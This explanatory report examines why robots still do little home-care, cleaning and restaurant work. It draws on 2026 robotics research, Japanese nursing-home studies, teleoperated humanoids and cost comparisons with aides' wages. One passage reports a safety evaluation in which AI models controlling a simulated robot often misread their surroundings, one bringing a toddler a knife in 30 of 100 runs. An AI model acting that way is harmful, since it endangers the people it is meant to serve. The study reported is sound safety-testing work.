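An ordinary task illustrates why robots do so little of this work. An aide has to get an 84-year-old client out of bed, into the bathroom, undressed and washed. The client weighs 60 kilograms and can stand for a minute or two if someone steadies her.

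An aide helping a woman sit up in bed first asks how she slept, and learns that her hip hurts. The aide then slides an arm behind the woman's shoulders and raises her slowly. A robot doing this would have to sense where and how hard it was pressing on a body that is soft and keeps moving. It would need to press hard enough to keep her from sliding, but not so hard that it bruised her or tore her skin. It would also have to interpret resistance, because a stiff arm can mean a bad joint, pain or fright, and the aide would respond differently to each.

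Touch is very important in this work but barely affects the ability-based ranking. When Sartor and colleagues removed one capability at a time, the order of occupations changed least without touch and force sensing. They acknowledge that their method treats capabilities as separate, so it cannot represent a task that needs several at once. The aide needs grip, balance, touch and conversation together for ten minutes or more.

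The next task is handling the nightdress, which changes shape whenever anyone moves it and has an arm inside. Robots struggle with much simpler flexible objects. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, describes plugging in connectors on flexible cables as notoriously difficult because the cables twist and sag.

Bathing a client is hard for a robot partly because water makes skin and floors slippery and steam fogs cameras. A small bathroom already has to hold the client, the aide and a walking frame, which leaves little room for a robot. A machine strong enough to catch a falling adult is likely to be heavy and wide, and could injure the client if it toppled.

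The client also has to agree throughout the task. She may accept a shower and then refuse to have her hair washed, perhaps by flinching instead of speaking. A client with dementia may say yes and forget within minutes. The aide can coax her, wait, or leave the hair until tomorrow. A robot would have to distinguish refusal from hesitation, because carrying on after a refusal would be using force, and stopping at every hesitation would leave her wet and cold.

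A single mistake can seriously hurt someone. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that the best warehouse picking robots succeed more than 99 percent of the time, perhaps 99.9 percent. If the trip to the shower has ten steps and a robot performs each one with 99 percent reliability, it would complete all ten on about 90 percent of mornings and fail at something on about 35 days a year. With 99.9 percent reliability, it would still fail on three or four. Many failures would be harmless, and a good robot would recover from some of them. But when a woman is falling, there is no time to wait for a person to come over, as a warehouse robot can when it can't handle an item.

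Engineers could adapt the room to the robot instead of building a robot that copies the aide. A wider door, a ceiling rail and a shower built around the machine would make the room more predictable. A care home with fifty identical bathrooms could spread the cost over many residents, while a family with one old bathroom could not. Aides in institutions are therefore likely to face robots sooner than aides in private homes, even though O\*NET lists much the same tasks for both.

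### Cleaning a warehouse and cleaning a home

The setting matters just as much for cleaners. A warehouse floor is flat and open, and the company can keep it clear, close an aisle, and run a machine at night. A cleaning robot there mostly has to navigate, and Rivière and Denain judged in February 2026 that robots could already do that well enough for regular commercial use.

Most of the work in a home involves handling objects. Before cleaning the floor, someone has to pick up the socks, the newspaper and yesterday's plate, and decide where each belongs. A crumpled tissue on the bedside table may be rubbish or may have a hearing aid in it. Rivière and Denain found that robots handled objects reliably when tasks were simple and the surroundings controlled, but became less reliable as tasks grew longer or the surroundings more variable. A warehouse can stay the same for years, but people at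 home buy new pans and move the furniture, and they would not want to retrain a robot each time.

Of the six household tasks that Rivière and Denain assessed, folding laundry and tidying were closest to real use. Robots had done both in unfamiliar homes with unfamiliar objects. They were unreliable at parts of kitchen cleaning, and no robot had yet closed a full rubbish bag and carried it out as one continuous job. The gap between what robots had demonstrated and the whole task was widest in cooking. Robots had grilled meat and made a sandwich, but none had attempted a complete pasta dish or salad.

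Robots were also typically three to ten times slower than people. Their slowness matters a great deal when a client is sitting on a shower chair, but less for housework, because a machine can fold towels all afternoon while the owner is out.

Because of these differences, the score of 0.69 for building and grounds work is hard to apply to any one cleaner. This job family includes janitors and maids, but also tree trimmers, who are among the 20 occupations most exposed to robots. A machine could do most of the work of a janitor who cleans airport floors all night. A maid in a private house may spend only a small part of her day cleaning open floor. Hotel rooms fall in between because they have a standard layout but a different mess every morning.

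### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists have known for decades that tasks people find easy can be very hard for machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that sight and movement feel effortless, despite their complexity, because evolution has refined them over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, he argued, and feels difficult mainly because people are not very good at it.

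In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker expected intelligent machines to threaten stock analysts and engineers, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades. He has been largely right about gardeners and cooks so far, but receptionists were a poor choice because so much of their work is language.

Moravec's paradox is too strong as a general rule about physical work. Computers have become good at recognising faces and speech, which his argument would also have counted as hard problems. Robots can do about three-quarters of physical work in some setting, according to Anthropic. Pile-driver operators, whose work is very physical, top the ranking by Sartor and colleagues. Machines have the most difficulty handling soft, varied or fragile things in a place that keeps changing, which is what an aide does for most of the day.

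How soon robots can do this work depends largely on why it is hard for them. If the reason is the complexity of hands and nerves that evolved over millions of years, progress could stay slow however much companies spend. Another possible reason is a shortage of data. Language models learned from vast amounts of text on the internet, but no comparable record exists of what a hand feels as it eases an arm into a sleeve. Companies can reduce this shortage by recording robots at work, training them in simulation, or drawing on models trained on text and images.

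### General-purpose robot control in 2026

Recent results give some support to the data explanation. Most leading robot companies now start from a *foundation model*, a large, broadly trained model that engineers adapt to particular tasks. Many of these are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Rivière and Denain cite a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. A broadly trained model matched or outperformed single-task models in nearly every case.

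General training has not yet made robots dependable. The company Physical Intelligence tested its robots on deliberately difficult household tasks, including opening a door with a key, mostly with less than nine hours of practice data per task. The robots succeeded about 52 percent of the time, which is impressive for so little practice but too low for care work.

A second line of research tests whether ordinary chatbots can run robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested general models from several companies, mostly in simulation. When the models had to direct a robot arm's movements themselves, in tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, the best model completed 5.5 percent of the tasks and several completed none. No model got a collapsed humanoid robot back on its feet. The models were also too slow to control a legged robot in real time, which takes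 about 83 decisions a second. They managed fewer than one, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model worked out its next move.

The models did much better when they supervised a specialised controller that handled the movements. They could guide a four-legged robot through simple spaces, and newer models were better at detecting when the controller was about to make a mistake. The pair still usually did worse than the controller alone, although the strongest models helped on tasks the controller could not do by itself.

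In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) ran a similar test on a real robot dog. In August 2025, Anthropic staff with no robotics expertise had spent a day getting the dog to do various tasks, which Claude could not do unaided. Less than a year later, a newer Claude model working alone was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on all the tasks the teams had completed. Much of this work was programming, such as working out how to connect to the robot. Anthropic reports that the model still struggled to use the dog to move a beach ball precisely, which fits Moravec's paradox.

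By December, general models had moved further into physical work. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the past year Google's Argon taught a humanoid to play cornhole, a beanbag-throwing game. Another general model, Astra, beat leading vision-language-action models at handling objects, even though it was not built specifically for robots. These results are a large change from the near-total failures in July, although the two sets of tests differ. They suggest that knowledge learned from text and images carries over to physical tasks better than the paradox would imply.

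Safety has not carried over as well. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put five recent Claude models through six everyday situations, first as written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always acted safely in the written version, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so such failures would be far rarer in a real household. But noticing what is within a child's reach is a basic duty of a childcare worker, and a model that can describe this duty may still fail to carry it out.

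Bhamidipaty and colleagues also collected old forecasts of household robots. In 1983, a Wall Street analyst thought a real market was ten years away. In 2005, South Korea's information minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. This record is a good reason to distrust precise dates, though the forecasters had nothing like today's general models to base their predictions on.

Robots are unlikely to take over all parts of an aide's job at the same time. They have already folded laundry and tidied rooms in unfamiliar homes, where a mistake might ruin a shirt or break a cup. Washing and lifting a frail person require a far better sense of touch and far fewer mistakes. An agency could therefore have a robot that does housework years before it has one that can help someone shower. It might then shorten each visit but still need to send an aide.

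## What robots have done in care homes, households and restaurants

Most of the evidence on how robots affect care staff comes from Japanese nursing homes, because few other countries have put many robots into long-term care. Japan has a strong reason to try them because 29 percent of its population is 65 or over and, according to recent official estimates, it will be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. The government began subsidising nursing homes' purchases of care robots in 2015, but most of what the homes bought does not look like a mechanical aide.

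### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Two papers by overlapping teams of economists study robots in nursing homes. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a national survey of 857 homes in 2017. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) uses surveys the team ran itself in early 2020 and 2022, when robots had become much more common.

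The Japanese government counts a machine as a robot if it senses something, makes a decision and takes a physical action. This includes bed pads and sensors that alert staff when a resident is about to fall out of bed. Experience Life's *Pumping Irony* reports that nearly three-quarters of care homes used a robot in 2022, and that these monitoring systems were the most popular. In 2017 the share was 26 percent, and only about 25 of 857 homes had a robot that helped with bathing.

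The table shows the 2017 figures alongside the patterns Lee and colleagues later summarised in a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

| Type of robot | What it does | Homes using it, 2017 | Pattern in homes with more of them, 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Alerts staff when a resident leaves the bed or falls | 14.9% | More staff and residents, fewer bed sores, less use of restraints |
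| Transfer | Helps staff lift and move residents | 7.7% | More residents, higher revenue, longer waiting lists |
| Mobility | Helps residents walk, wash or use the toilet | 5.3% | More falls |
| Communication | Talks to residents or comforts them | 2.8% | Grouped with monitoring |

Care homes with more robots employed slightly more people. The average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 3 percent more care staff, or 1.2 extra caregivers or nurses. Staff also left less often in homes with more robots. According to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes*, this link was mainly between monitoring robots and the retention of part-time, less experienced workers.

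Falls may have increased with mobility robots because frail residents tried to move about more. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated with Productivity* (2024) summarises an earlier version of the study, which found 7 percent fewer falls at night in homes that used robots of any kind. Both results could be true, since bed sensors and walking aids affect falls in different ways.

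None of these patterns proves that robots caused the change, because homes with robots already differed from homes without them. In 2017, 59 percent of homes with robots were trying to improve wages to keep staff, compared with 45 percent of homes without. A home that pays its aides better may keep them whether or not it buys robots.

### Using subsidies to look for cause and effect

Eggleston and colleagues tried to solve this problem by using differences in robot subsidies across Japan's prefectures (regional governments). Prefectures typically paid half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000. Each decided in advance how many robots it would support, from none to slightly more than one per nursing home. Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, so the researchers treated the differences between their plans as largely accidental. This approach, called an *instrumental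 variable* method, uses only the part of robot adoption that the subsidy plans explain and leaves out the part that depends on how well a home is run.

One extra planned robot per home raised a home's chance of having a robot by about 43 percentage points. The published estimates imply that it also raised the number of care workers by about 12 percent. If the plans affected staffing only through robots, adopting robots raised the number of care workers by about 28 percent (12 ÷ 0.43). The same method gives an increase of 39 percent for nurses. Managers of homes with robots were 26 percentage points less likely to say they had trouble keeping staff.

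These effects are too large to take literally. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28 percent increase means about a dozen more, at a time when the typical robot was a monitoring device. A direct comparison of homes with and without robots, adjusted for their other characteristics, gives a difference of only about 4 percent. Prefectures that favoured robots may also have helped homes recruit in other ways. Eggleston and colleagues adjusted for some of those programmes, but they had data on each home for only one year, so they could not see how its staffing changed after a robot arrived.

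The direction of the effect is more believable, because Lee and colleagues found the same direction in different data. But a home with more workers doesn't necessarily provide more care. All of the increase that Eggleston and colleagues found was among non-regular staff, who often work part-time and have fewer benefits. Neither paper's published results show an increase in total hours of care, and Eggleston and colleagues had no data on hours. If a home replaced one full-time aide with two half-time aides, its headcount would rise but residents would get no extra care.

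Robots may have made some secure jobs less common without reducing the number of people employed. According to ITIF's summary, the number of full-time care workers fell by 3 percent while total staff increased. The subsidy study also estimates a fall in regular care workers, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

The evidence on revenue is mixed too. The earlier version of the 2025 paper linked robots to 2 percent higher revenue, but the subsidy study found no clear effect. Japan's government sets the price of care, and long-stay homes are about 97 percent full, so homes can do little to raise revenue in the short run.

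The most common robots took over a task, or part of one. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32 percent of workers who had used monitoring robots said the devices reduced visits to residents' rooms. An aide on a night shift no longer has to open every door to check that residents are asleep, but she still has to go and help when the alarm goes off.

### The lifting robot that aides refused

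The anthropologist James Wright saw much less success with robots at Sakura, a nursing home in Kanagawa Prefecture. For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (Wright, 2023), he studied the home's staff and the engineers on a large government care-robot project. Sakura held six-week trials of three robots: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a furry seal that responds to touch; and Pepper, a humanoid that led recreation sessions.

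Hug, a lifting robot, seemed the most likely to succeed because more than 80 percent of the aides had back pain and they still lifted residents by hand. But in *Relatives and Robots*, Wright told Danely that the aides rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than the other robots. They wanted to care for residents with their own hands, and one aide thought it disrespectful to move an old person "like a piece of luggage".

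The robots also created work. According to a passage from Wright in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, staff had to move the robots, clean them, start them up, explain them repeatedly to residents, watch them constantly and put them away afterwards. Some residents enjoyed the robots, especially Paro. But the director decided that none of the three saved enough staff time, and Sakura didn't adopt them.

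The three care robots at Sakura did not replace any of the aides' work, but the aides were not hostile to technology in general. They already kept records on iPads, and the home later bought robotic vacuum cleaners, which took over a job the aides disliked.

### Why the economists and the anthropologist disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from studying different machines. The economists' most favourable results are for monitoring robots, which Sakura did not test. In 2017 only 3.3 percent of homes had lifting machines of Hug's type, and 2.8 percent had communication robots like Paro and Pepper. A bed sensor works without an aide beside it, but Pepper needs someone to bring it in and keep the session going.

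In January 2020 the economists surveyed more than 700 nursing-home managers, and about 88 percent agreed that lifting machines like Hug reduced workers' physical burden. Wright instead spoke to the people who would have to use the machine. Aides may refuse to use Hug even if managers are right that it spares their backs.

Surveys may also count robots that nobody uses. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver*, a nursing home case study, notes that about half of the Japanese facilities with robotic equipment did not seem to use it effectively. But the same researchers had earlier found that caregivers who used lifting equipment for a long time talked to residents more, and that both smiled more often. Sakura's six-week trials may have been too short for staff to get used to the equipment.

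The staffing figures have two possible explanations. Robots may have made the job easier, so that more aides stayed, or they may have created chores that required more staff. Better retention supports the first explanation, at least for monitoring robots. The second is plausible for robots that need an operator. *Retaining Healthcare Workers*, a review of ways to keep health staff, describes a study in which nurses who spent more effort keeping robots running felt more time pressure and left more care undone. Records of how aides spend their hours before and after a robot arrives would help show which explanation is right.

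### Trials of humanoids with older people

Humanoid robots have a head, a torso and arms, so they look more like possible replacements for an aide than bed sensors do. In trials with older people, though, researchers have mostly used them for conversation and exercise. *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies published up to April 2025. The robots provided social interaction in 23 of them, provided cognitive training in 15, and encouraged physical activity in 11. Pepper was the most common robot, used in 15 studies.

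Many of the studies reported that older people liked the robots, talked more or felt better. Some found improvements in memory tasks or movement. But others found no lasting benefit for dementia symptoms, depression or quality of life, and in at least one study the early benefits faded.

The studies were too weakly designed to settle the matter. Only four of the 59 were randomised controlled trials, in which researchers choose at random who gets the robot. More than half of the studies had 25 or fewer participants. In 30 of the 55 studies that reported how long the robot was used, it was used for a week or less. A talking robot is a novelty in a care home, and a week is too short to tell whether residents enjoy the robot or just the change in routine.

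The studies contain even less evidence about jobs, but what there is suggests that humanoids in care trials replaced no workers and took over few of their tasks. Fourteen studies included paid caregivers as participants. Four suggested that a humanoid could reduce caregivers' workload, while another found that helping residents use the technology increased it. Cui and colleagues found that most of the robots depended on people to start them, keep them safe and deal with anything unexpected. They point out that research has neglected feeding, toileting, bathing and changing a person's position, which take up much of an aide's day.

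In 27 of the 69 studies covered by the review *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities*, researchers, nursing staff or relatives had to help run the robot sessions. According to the review, researchers often cite staff shortages as a reason for their work but seldom measure how the robots affect staff.

A few researchers are now testing robots on more intimate care. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee of Cornell University presented a trial in which a feeding robot spent a month in a home. At the same meeting, in October, Tamon Miyake of Waseda University described humanoids that help dress and reposition people. These tasks are much closer to an aide's main work. A month of feeding one person is a more demanding test than an afternoon with Pepper, but one trial can't show how often such a robot would fail across hundreds of homes.

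### A reminder robot in New Hampshire

Brian and Brenda Marquis, a couple in Durham, New Hampshire, have a robot they call Robbie. Brian has a traumatic brain injury and dementia, and Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. They had struggled to find enough home care workers, and their second service dog had died. Brenda wrote to Momotaz Begum, a computer scientist at the nearby University of New Hampshire, to ask about robotic dogs.

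Begum's laboratory instead supplied a Stretch 4, a slim wheeled robot that some people compare to a coat rack. According to the Associated Press story *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, 2026), it rolls into the living room several times a day. It asks Brian whether he wants to exercise, plays a workout video on its screen if he agrees, and reminds him to eat lunch and drink water.

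A phone could give the same reminders, but Brian might leave it in another room, whereas Robbie can go and find him. The robot doesn't lift him, wash him or cook lunch, so an aide who came to do those things would still have nearly all of her work. Robbie took over some of the prompting that Brenda would otherwise do, or an aide if they could have found one, and no paid worker lost a job.

Begum told UNH, the university's news service, that Robbie can operate autonomously in real homes but is "a research prototype maintained by graduate students". For now, any estimate of the labour it saves should also account for the students' time. Her team plans a larger randomised trial after the pilots.

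### Humanoids for sale and the people who operate them

Companies have also begun to offer humanoids to households. In October 2025 the robot company 1X started taking orders for Neo, a soft-bodied humanoid, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. Its rival Figure introduced a model for the home the same month but did not announce a consumer price. Earlier that year the Chinese company Unitree had advertised a small humanoid from about $5,900, but it was better suited to research and acrobatics than to housework.

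Much of the advertised housework involved *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot remotely. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried 1X's Neo robot before its launch, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset directed every chore she saw. Neo took just over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge, and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X said Neo could open doors and fetch some objects by itself. For chores it had not learned, owners could book a remote operator, and 1X could use recordings of the sessions to train the robot.

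Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, was still sceptical of humanoid robots in 2026. He told Nautilus, in *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, that companies were building them but not putting them to useful work. He said the robots could do backflips but could not tie a shoe or chop vegetables. Some of his examples may soon be out of date, because general-purpose models improved so much at handling objects over the year. But a household needs a robot to do a chore every day, and one good demonstration doesn't show that it can.

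If a family replaces its cleaner with a teleoperated robot, the cleaner loses the work, but a remote operator now does it, perhaps from another country. For the cleaner, this is more like a factory moving abroad than like automation. On Stern's timings, the work also takes more labour than before, because a person in the kitchen could load three items into a dishwasher in well under a minute.

The amount of labour that teleoperation saves depends on how many robots one operator can handle. With one operator per robot, teleoperation moves a whole job elsewhere. *Rest of World* reported in 2025 that workers in Manila each monitored about 50 robots restocking shelves in Tokyo convenience stores. They took control when a robot made a mistake, which happened about 4 percent of the time. At that rate, an hour of direct control can in principle support 25 hours of robot work, so most of the labour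 disappears and the small remainder moves to Manila.

Remote control can also open jobs to people who could not otherwise do them. At the DAWN café in Tokyo, people with severe disabilities serve customers through robots they control from home. A person still does the serving, so the robots have not automated the waiter's job.

Eggleston and colleagues describe care as almost impossible to move abroad, because aides have to be where their clients are. Teleoperated robots weaken that claim for tidying and laundry, but less so for bathing, where a delay in the connection could keep the operator from reacting to a slip in time. A domestic worker who mainly cleans is therefore more exposed to competition from remote operators than an aide who mainly washes and lifts people.

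### What experts expected of housework

In 2023, before the current wave of humanoid robots, *The Future(s) of Unpaid Work* by Vili Lehdonvirta, Ekaterina Hertog and colleagues reported a survey of 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan about 17 household and care tasks. On average, the experts thought that within ten years automation could save 39 percent of the time people spent on these tasks. Their estimates were highest for grocery shopping, at 59 percent, and lowest for physical childcare, at 21 percent.

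Experts' backgrounds influenced their estimates. In Britain, men expected more automation than women did, while in Japan women expected more. None of the experts could observe a general-purpose home robot in ordinary use, so they were making informed guesses about what would be possible, not about what families would buy.

The ten years are not over, but the ranking already looks partly right. Childcare has changed little, as the experts expected. Grocery shopping is easy to hand over because it doesn't require a robot in the home. A family can order online, or ask an AI agent to do it, and a worker picks the food off the shelf and delivers it. Like teleoperation, this saves the family time without necessarily automating the work.

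Rivière and Denain found that robots have progressed much further with laundry and tidying than with cooking. Robotic vacuum cleaners remain the clearest success in ordinary homes. They automate one task, and they work best when someone has cleared the floor first.

### Restaurants, hotels and shop floors

Restaurants are easier for robots because the tables don't move and the same routes repeat all evening. Skylark, a large Japanese restaurant company, had about 3,000 serving robots in some 2,100 restaurants by the end of 2022. They carry food from the kitchen to the table, where customers usually take the plates off the robots' shelves themselves. Skylark reported that its staff walked about 40 percent less and cleared tables about a third faster.

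The restaurant robots took over carrying, which is a larger part of a waiter's job than giving reminders is of an aide's. Customers in these restaurants also order on tablets, so machines now handle two of the waiter's main duties. Staff still seat people, clear up and deal with complaints. If the robots displace waiters, the first sign will probably be fewer shifts or less hiring.

The best-known withdrawal of robots was also in Japan, at the Henn na Hotel near Nagasaki. The hotel opened in 2015 with robots at reception and eventually had 243 of them. By early 2019, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, it had removed more than half because they annoyed guests and created work for staff. A talking doll in the bedrooms responded to snoring as if it were a request, waking guests by asking what they wanted. The luggage robots could reach only about two dozen of the hotel's roughly 100 rooms.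 Many of these robots had not actually replaced workers or taken over tasks, because employees had to step in.

A hotel that tried again today would probably succeed with more of the robots. The doll and the reception robots misunderstood people or couldn't answer their questions, and language models could fix much of that. They would help much less with a luggage robot that can't get to the room. The receptionist's job was protected from automation in 2019 largely because the software was bad, and much of that protection has since gone.

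Robots have succeeded in commercial cleaning with less attention. In 2019 Walmart announced that it would have self-driving floor scrubbers in more than 1,800 of its American stores. An employee drives the machine around the store to teach it a route, which it can then repeat by itself. The scrubber does a task that once took a janitor much of a shift. Janitors still have to clean the toilets, empty the bins and move whatever customers have left in the aisles, but a store may need fewer janitor hours.

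## Cost, preference and law as barriers

A large store can spread the price of a floor scrubber over many hours of work because it has a lot of open floor to clean. A towel-folding robot in one client's home would stand idle for most of the week. Cost is one reason a person may keep a task that a machine can do. Clients may also prefer a person, and the law may require one. Some of these barriers will probably last much longer than others.

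### What robots cost compared with people

A robot is *cost-competitive* at a task if it costs no more than a worker's pay for the same output. Anthropic found that robots could do 34 percent of working hours in at least one setting, but were cost-competitive at only 0.3 percent of job tasks.

The study compared what an employer would spend in a year to get the same amount of work from a person and from robots. According to 中村, the robot costs included purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. Anthropic used Claude to assess costs as well as abilities, so the result is a rough estimate.

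Whether a job is affordable to automate can depend on the tasks around the main one. 최 reports that robots can do 97 percent of the work in packing jobs, which are among the few where they compete on cost. A robot can also weld, but a welder moves large parts into place, climbs ladders and checks the finished joint, and automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Housework in a client's home is more like welding than packing, because the laundry has to be found, sorted and taken out of the machine before a robot can fold it.

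Robot prices have fallen by about 3 percent a year. If that continues, Anthropic expects the cost-competitive share of working hours to reach 10 percent in 40 years, when prices would be roughly 30 percent of today's level (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30). A 20 percent price cut, which would take about seven years at that rate, would raise the share only to 0.8 percent. These projections hold wages and the content of jobs fixed.

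### A worked example

To see where the cost of a household robot comes from, suppose a home care agency buys one for $20,000. The robot lasts three years, costs $4,000 a year to maintain, and works 1,500 hours a year at a third of human speed.

Yearly cost = $20,000 ÷ 3 + $4,000 ≈ $10,667

Cost per hour of running = $10,667 ÷ 1,500 ≈ $7

Cost of an hour's worth of human work = $7.11 × 3 ≈ $21

The robot costs only $7 an hour to run, but it still isn't competitive with the median aide, who earned about $17 an hour in 2025. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

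| Change | Cost of an hour's worth of human work |
|---|---|
| None | $21 |
| The robot costs $10,000, or lasts six years | $15 |
| The robot is free | $8 |
| It works at two-thirds of human speed | $11 |
| It works at a tenth of human speed | $71 |
| It works 3,000 hours a year | $11 |
| It works 10 hours a week | $62 |
| A person earning $15 an hour supervises five robots | $30 |

Speed affects the robot's cost the most. Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, and across that range the cost of replacing an hour of human work runs from $21 to $71. At just over two-fifths of human speed, this robot would match the aide's wage even if it got no cheaper. Hours of use matter almost as much. Halving the purchase price helps less, because the agency still has to pay for upkeep, and a slow robot needs three hours of upkeep for each hour of human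 work.

If a robot costs the same next year but works twice as fast, the cost of its work halves. This is a reason to be careful with any forecast that rests mainly on the price of robots.

The comparison also depends on who is buying. A family that hires through an agency pays for the agency's office, insurance and profit as well as the aide, commonly more than $30 an hour in total. A robot at $21 an hour would cost less, but that figure assumes 1,500 hours of work a year. A single family would probably not need that many, and at 10 hours a week the hourly cost triples. Agencies or apartment buildings that shared a robot among many clients would pay less per hour, if moving it between homes were cheap.

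At some advertised prices, a robot already costs less than an aide. 1X rents its Neo humanoid for $499 a month, which comes to about $12 for an hour's worth of human work on the same assumptions, if the rent covers all upkeep and no operator is needed. Agencies are not replacing aides with Neo at that price because the calculation includes only work the robot can finish by itself. If it folds the towels but an aide still has to come and help with the shower, the agency saves a few minutes of her visit and none of her travel time.

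### Low pay as protection

Low wages protect these jobs from automation. An aide paid $17 an hour is cheaper than a robot that costs $21 an hour. If her pay rose to $25, the robot would be cheaper for any housework it could do, even if the technology did not improve. Governments and unions that want to raise care workers' pay may therefore have to weigh higher wages against a greater risk of automation, as may an agency that raises wages to stop its aides from leaving for retail.

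There is some evidence of this effect in other low-paid work. In *People Versus Machines* (2018), Grace Lordan and David Neumark found that increases in American minimum wages reduced the share of low-skilled workers' jobs that were automatable. Most of those jobs involved routine tasks that existing machines could take over. Nobody can yet buy a machine that bathes people, so a pay rise for aides would mainly put the housework part of their job at risk of automation. The risk is greater for hotel cleaners and fast-food cooks, who repeat a few tasks in a fixed layout.

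Higher pay could also reduce the pressure to automate. Aides who earn more may stay longer, and an agency with enough staff has less reason to experiment with robots. Whether higher pay speeds or slows automation overall probably depends on how soon a usable machine will be available.

### Baumol's cost disease

Care workers' pay also depends on pay in the rest of the economy. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen asked why orchestras and theatres kept getting more expensive to run. A Beethoven string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did when he wrote it, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere. Economists call the resulting rise in the cost of labour-intensive services *Baumol's cost disease*.

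Suppose a factory worker and a care aide each earn $20 an hour. The factory worker makes ten lamps an hour, so the labour for each lamp costs $2. The aide bathes two clients an hour, so each bath costs $10 in labour. New machinery then doubles the factory worker's output to 20 lamps an hour, and the factory raises wages to $40. The labour for each lamp still costs $2. But the care agency must also pay close to $40 or lose its aides to the factory, and an aide still bathes only two clients an hour. Each bath now costs about $20 in labour, as much as ten lamps instead of five.

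In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), William Nordhaus tested the idea on American industries between 1948 and 2001 and found that prices rose faster where productivity grew slowly. The "disease" does not make a country poorer, since people in the example can afford more lamps and as many baths as before. The rising price becomes a political problem when taxes pay for the baths, because the government has to spend a growing share of its budget to buy the same care.

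When a government refuses to pay the rising cost of care, care wages fall behind those in other jobs, aides leave, and clients wait for help. Low pay and high turnover in American home care fit that pattern.

Baumol's argument also casts doubt on the 40-year projection's assumption that wages stay fixed. If aides' pay rose 1 percent a year faster than prices, while robots got 3 percent cheaper each year, robots would reach the same cost relative to wages in about 30 years. AI could make care more expensive by making office workers more productive and better paid, which would draw people out of care work. It could also hold care wages down if office workers who lost their jobs applied for care work instead.

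### Will robot prices follow the past trend?

The 3 percent rate comes from decades when most robots were industrial machines sold in modest numbers. Humanoids are new and have many competing makers, and the price of such products can fall much faster. Lithium-ion battery packs got nearly 90 percent cheaper during the 2010s, or about 20 percent a year. If robot prices fell at that rate, they would reach 30 percent of today's level in five or six years instead of 40 years. At 10 percent a year, it would take 11 to 12 years.

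A robot also has motors, gears and hands that wear out, and good hands are expensive to make, so its cost is not guaranteed to fall as battery costs did. But the 40-year figure is best read as what happens if nothing changes, and 中村 notes that the study also includes a scenario with faster progress.

Robots are already inexpensive to run in the right setting. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) puts the operating cost of Digit, a humanoid robot that works in Amazon warehouses, at an estimated $10 to $12 an hour, with a task success rate of 98 percent. That hourly cost is less than an aide's wage, but if Digit worked at half a person's speed, the same output would cost $20 to $24. A failure rate of one in 50 is also tolerable when moving plastic crates but not when helping a client on the stairs.

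AI may speed up the research too, as Claude's rapid progress with the robot dog suggests, although Ilie and colleagues say language models are far from solving robotics. If AI systems can write control software, run simulations and diagnose failures around the clock, robots' speed and reliability, which matter most in the worked example, could improve much faster than their prices fall.

Two publications from November 2026 disagree about how far such progress would go. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, a price trend from the past 50 years is weak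 evidence about the next ten, because far more capable researchers would be designing the robots.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect rapid progress and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Care work includes open-ended tasks, such as helping a frightened client have a good morning, where success is harder to check than a robot's grip on a cup.

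Many Japanese nursing homes bought robots and made little use of them, which supports Kapoor and his co-authors. But general models' ability to handle objects jumped between July and December 2026, and that favours the AI Futures Project. The two views also concern different stages. AI might design an excellent care robot in 2028, but companies would still have to build it, test it on frail people and persuade agencies to buy it.

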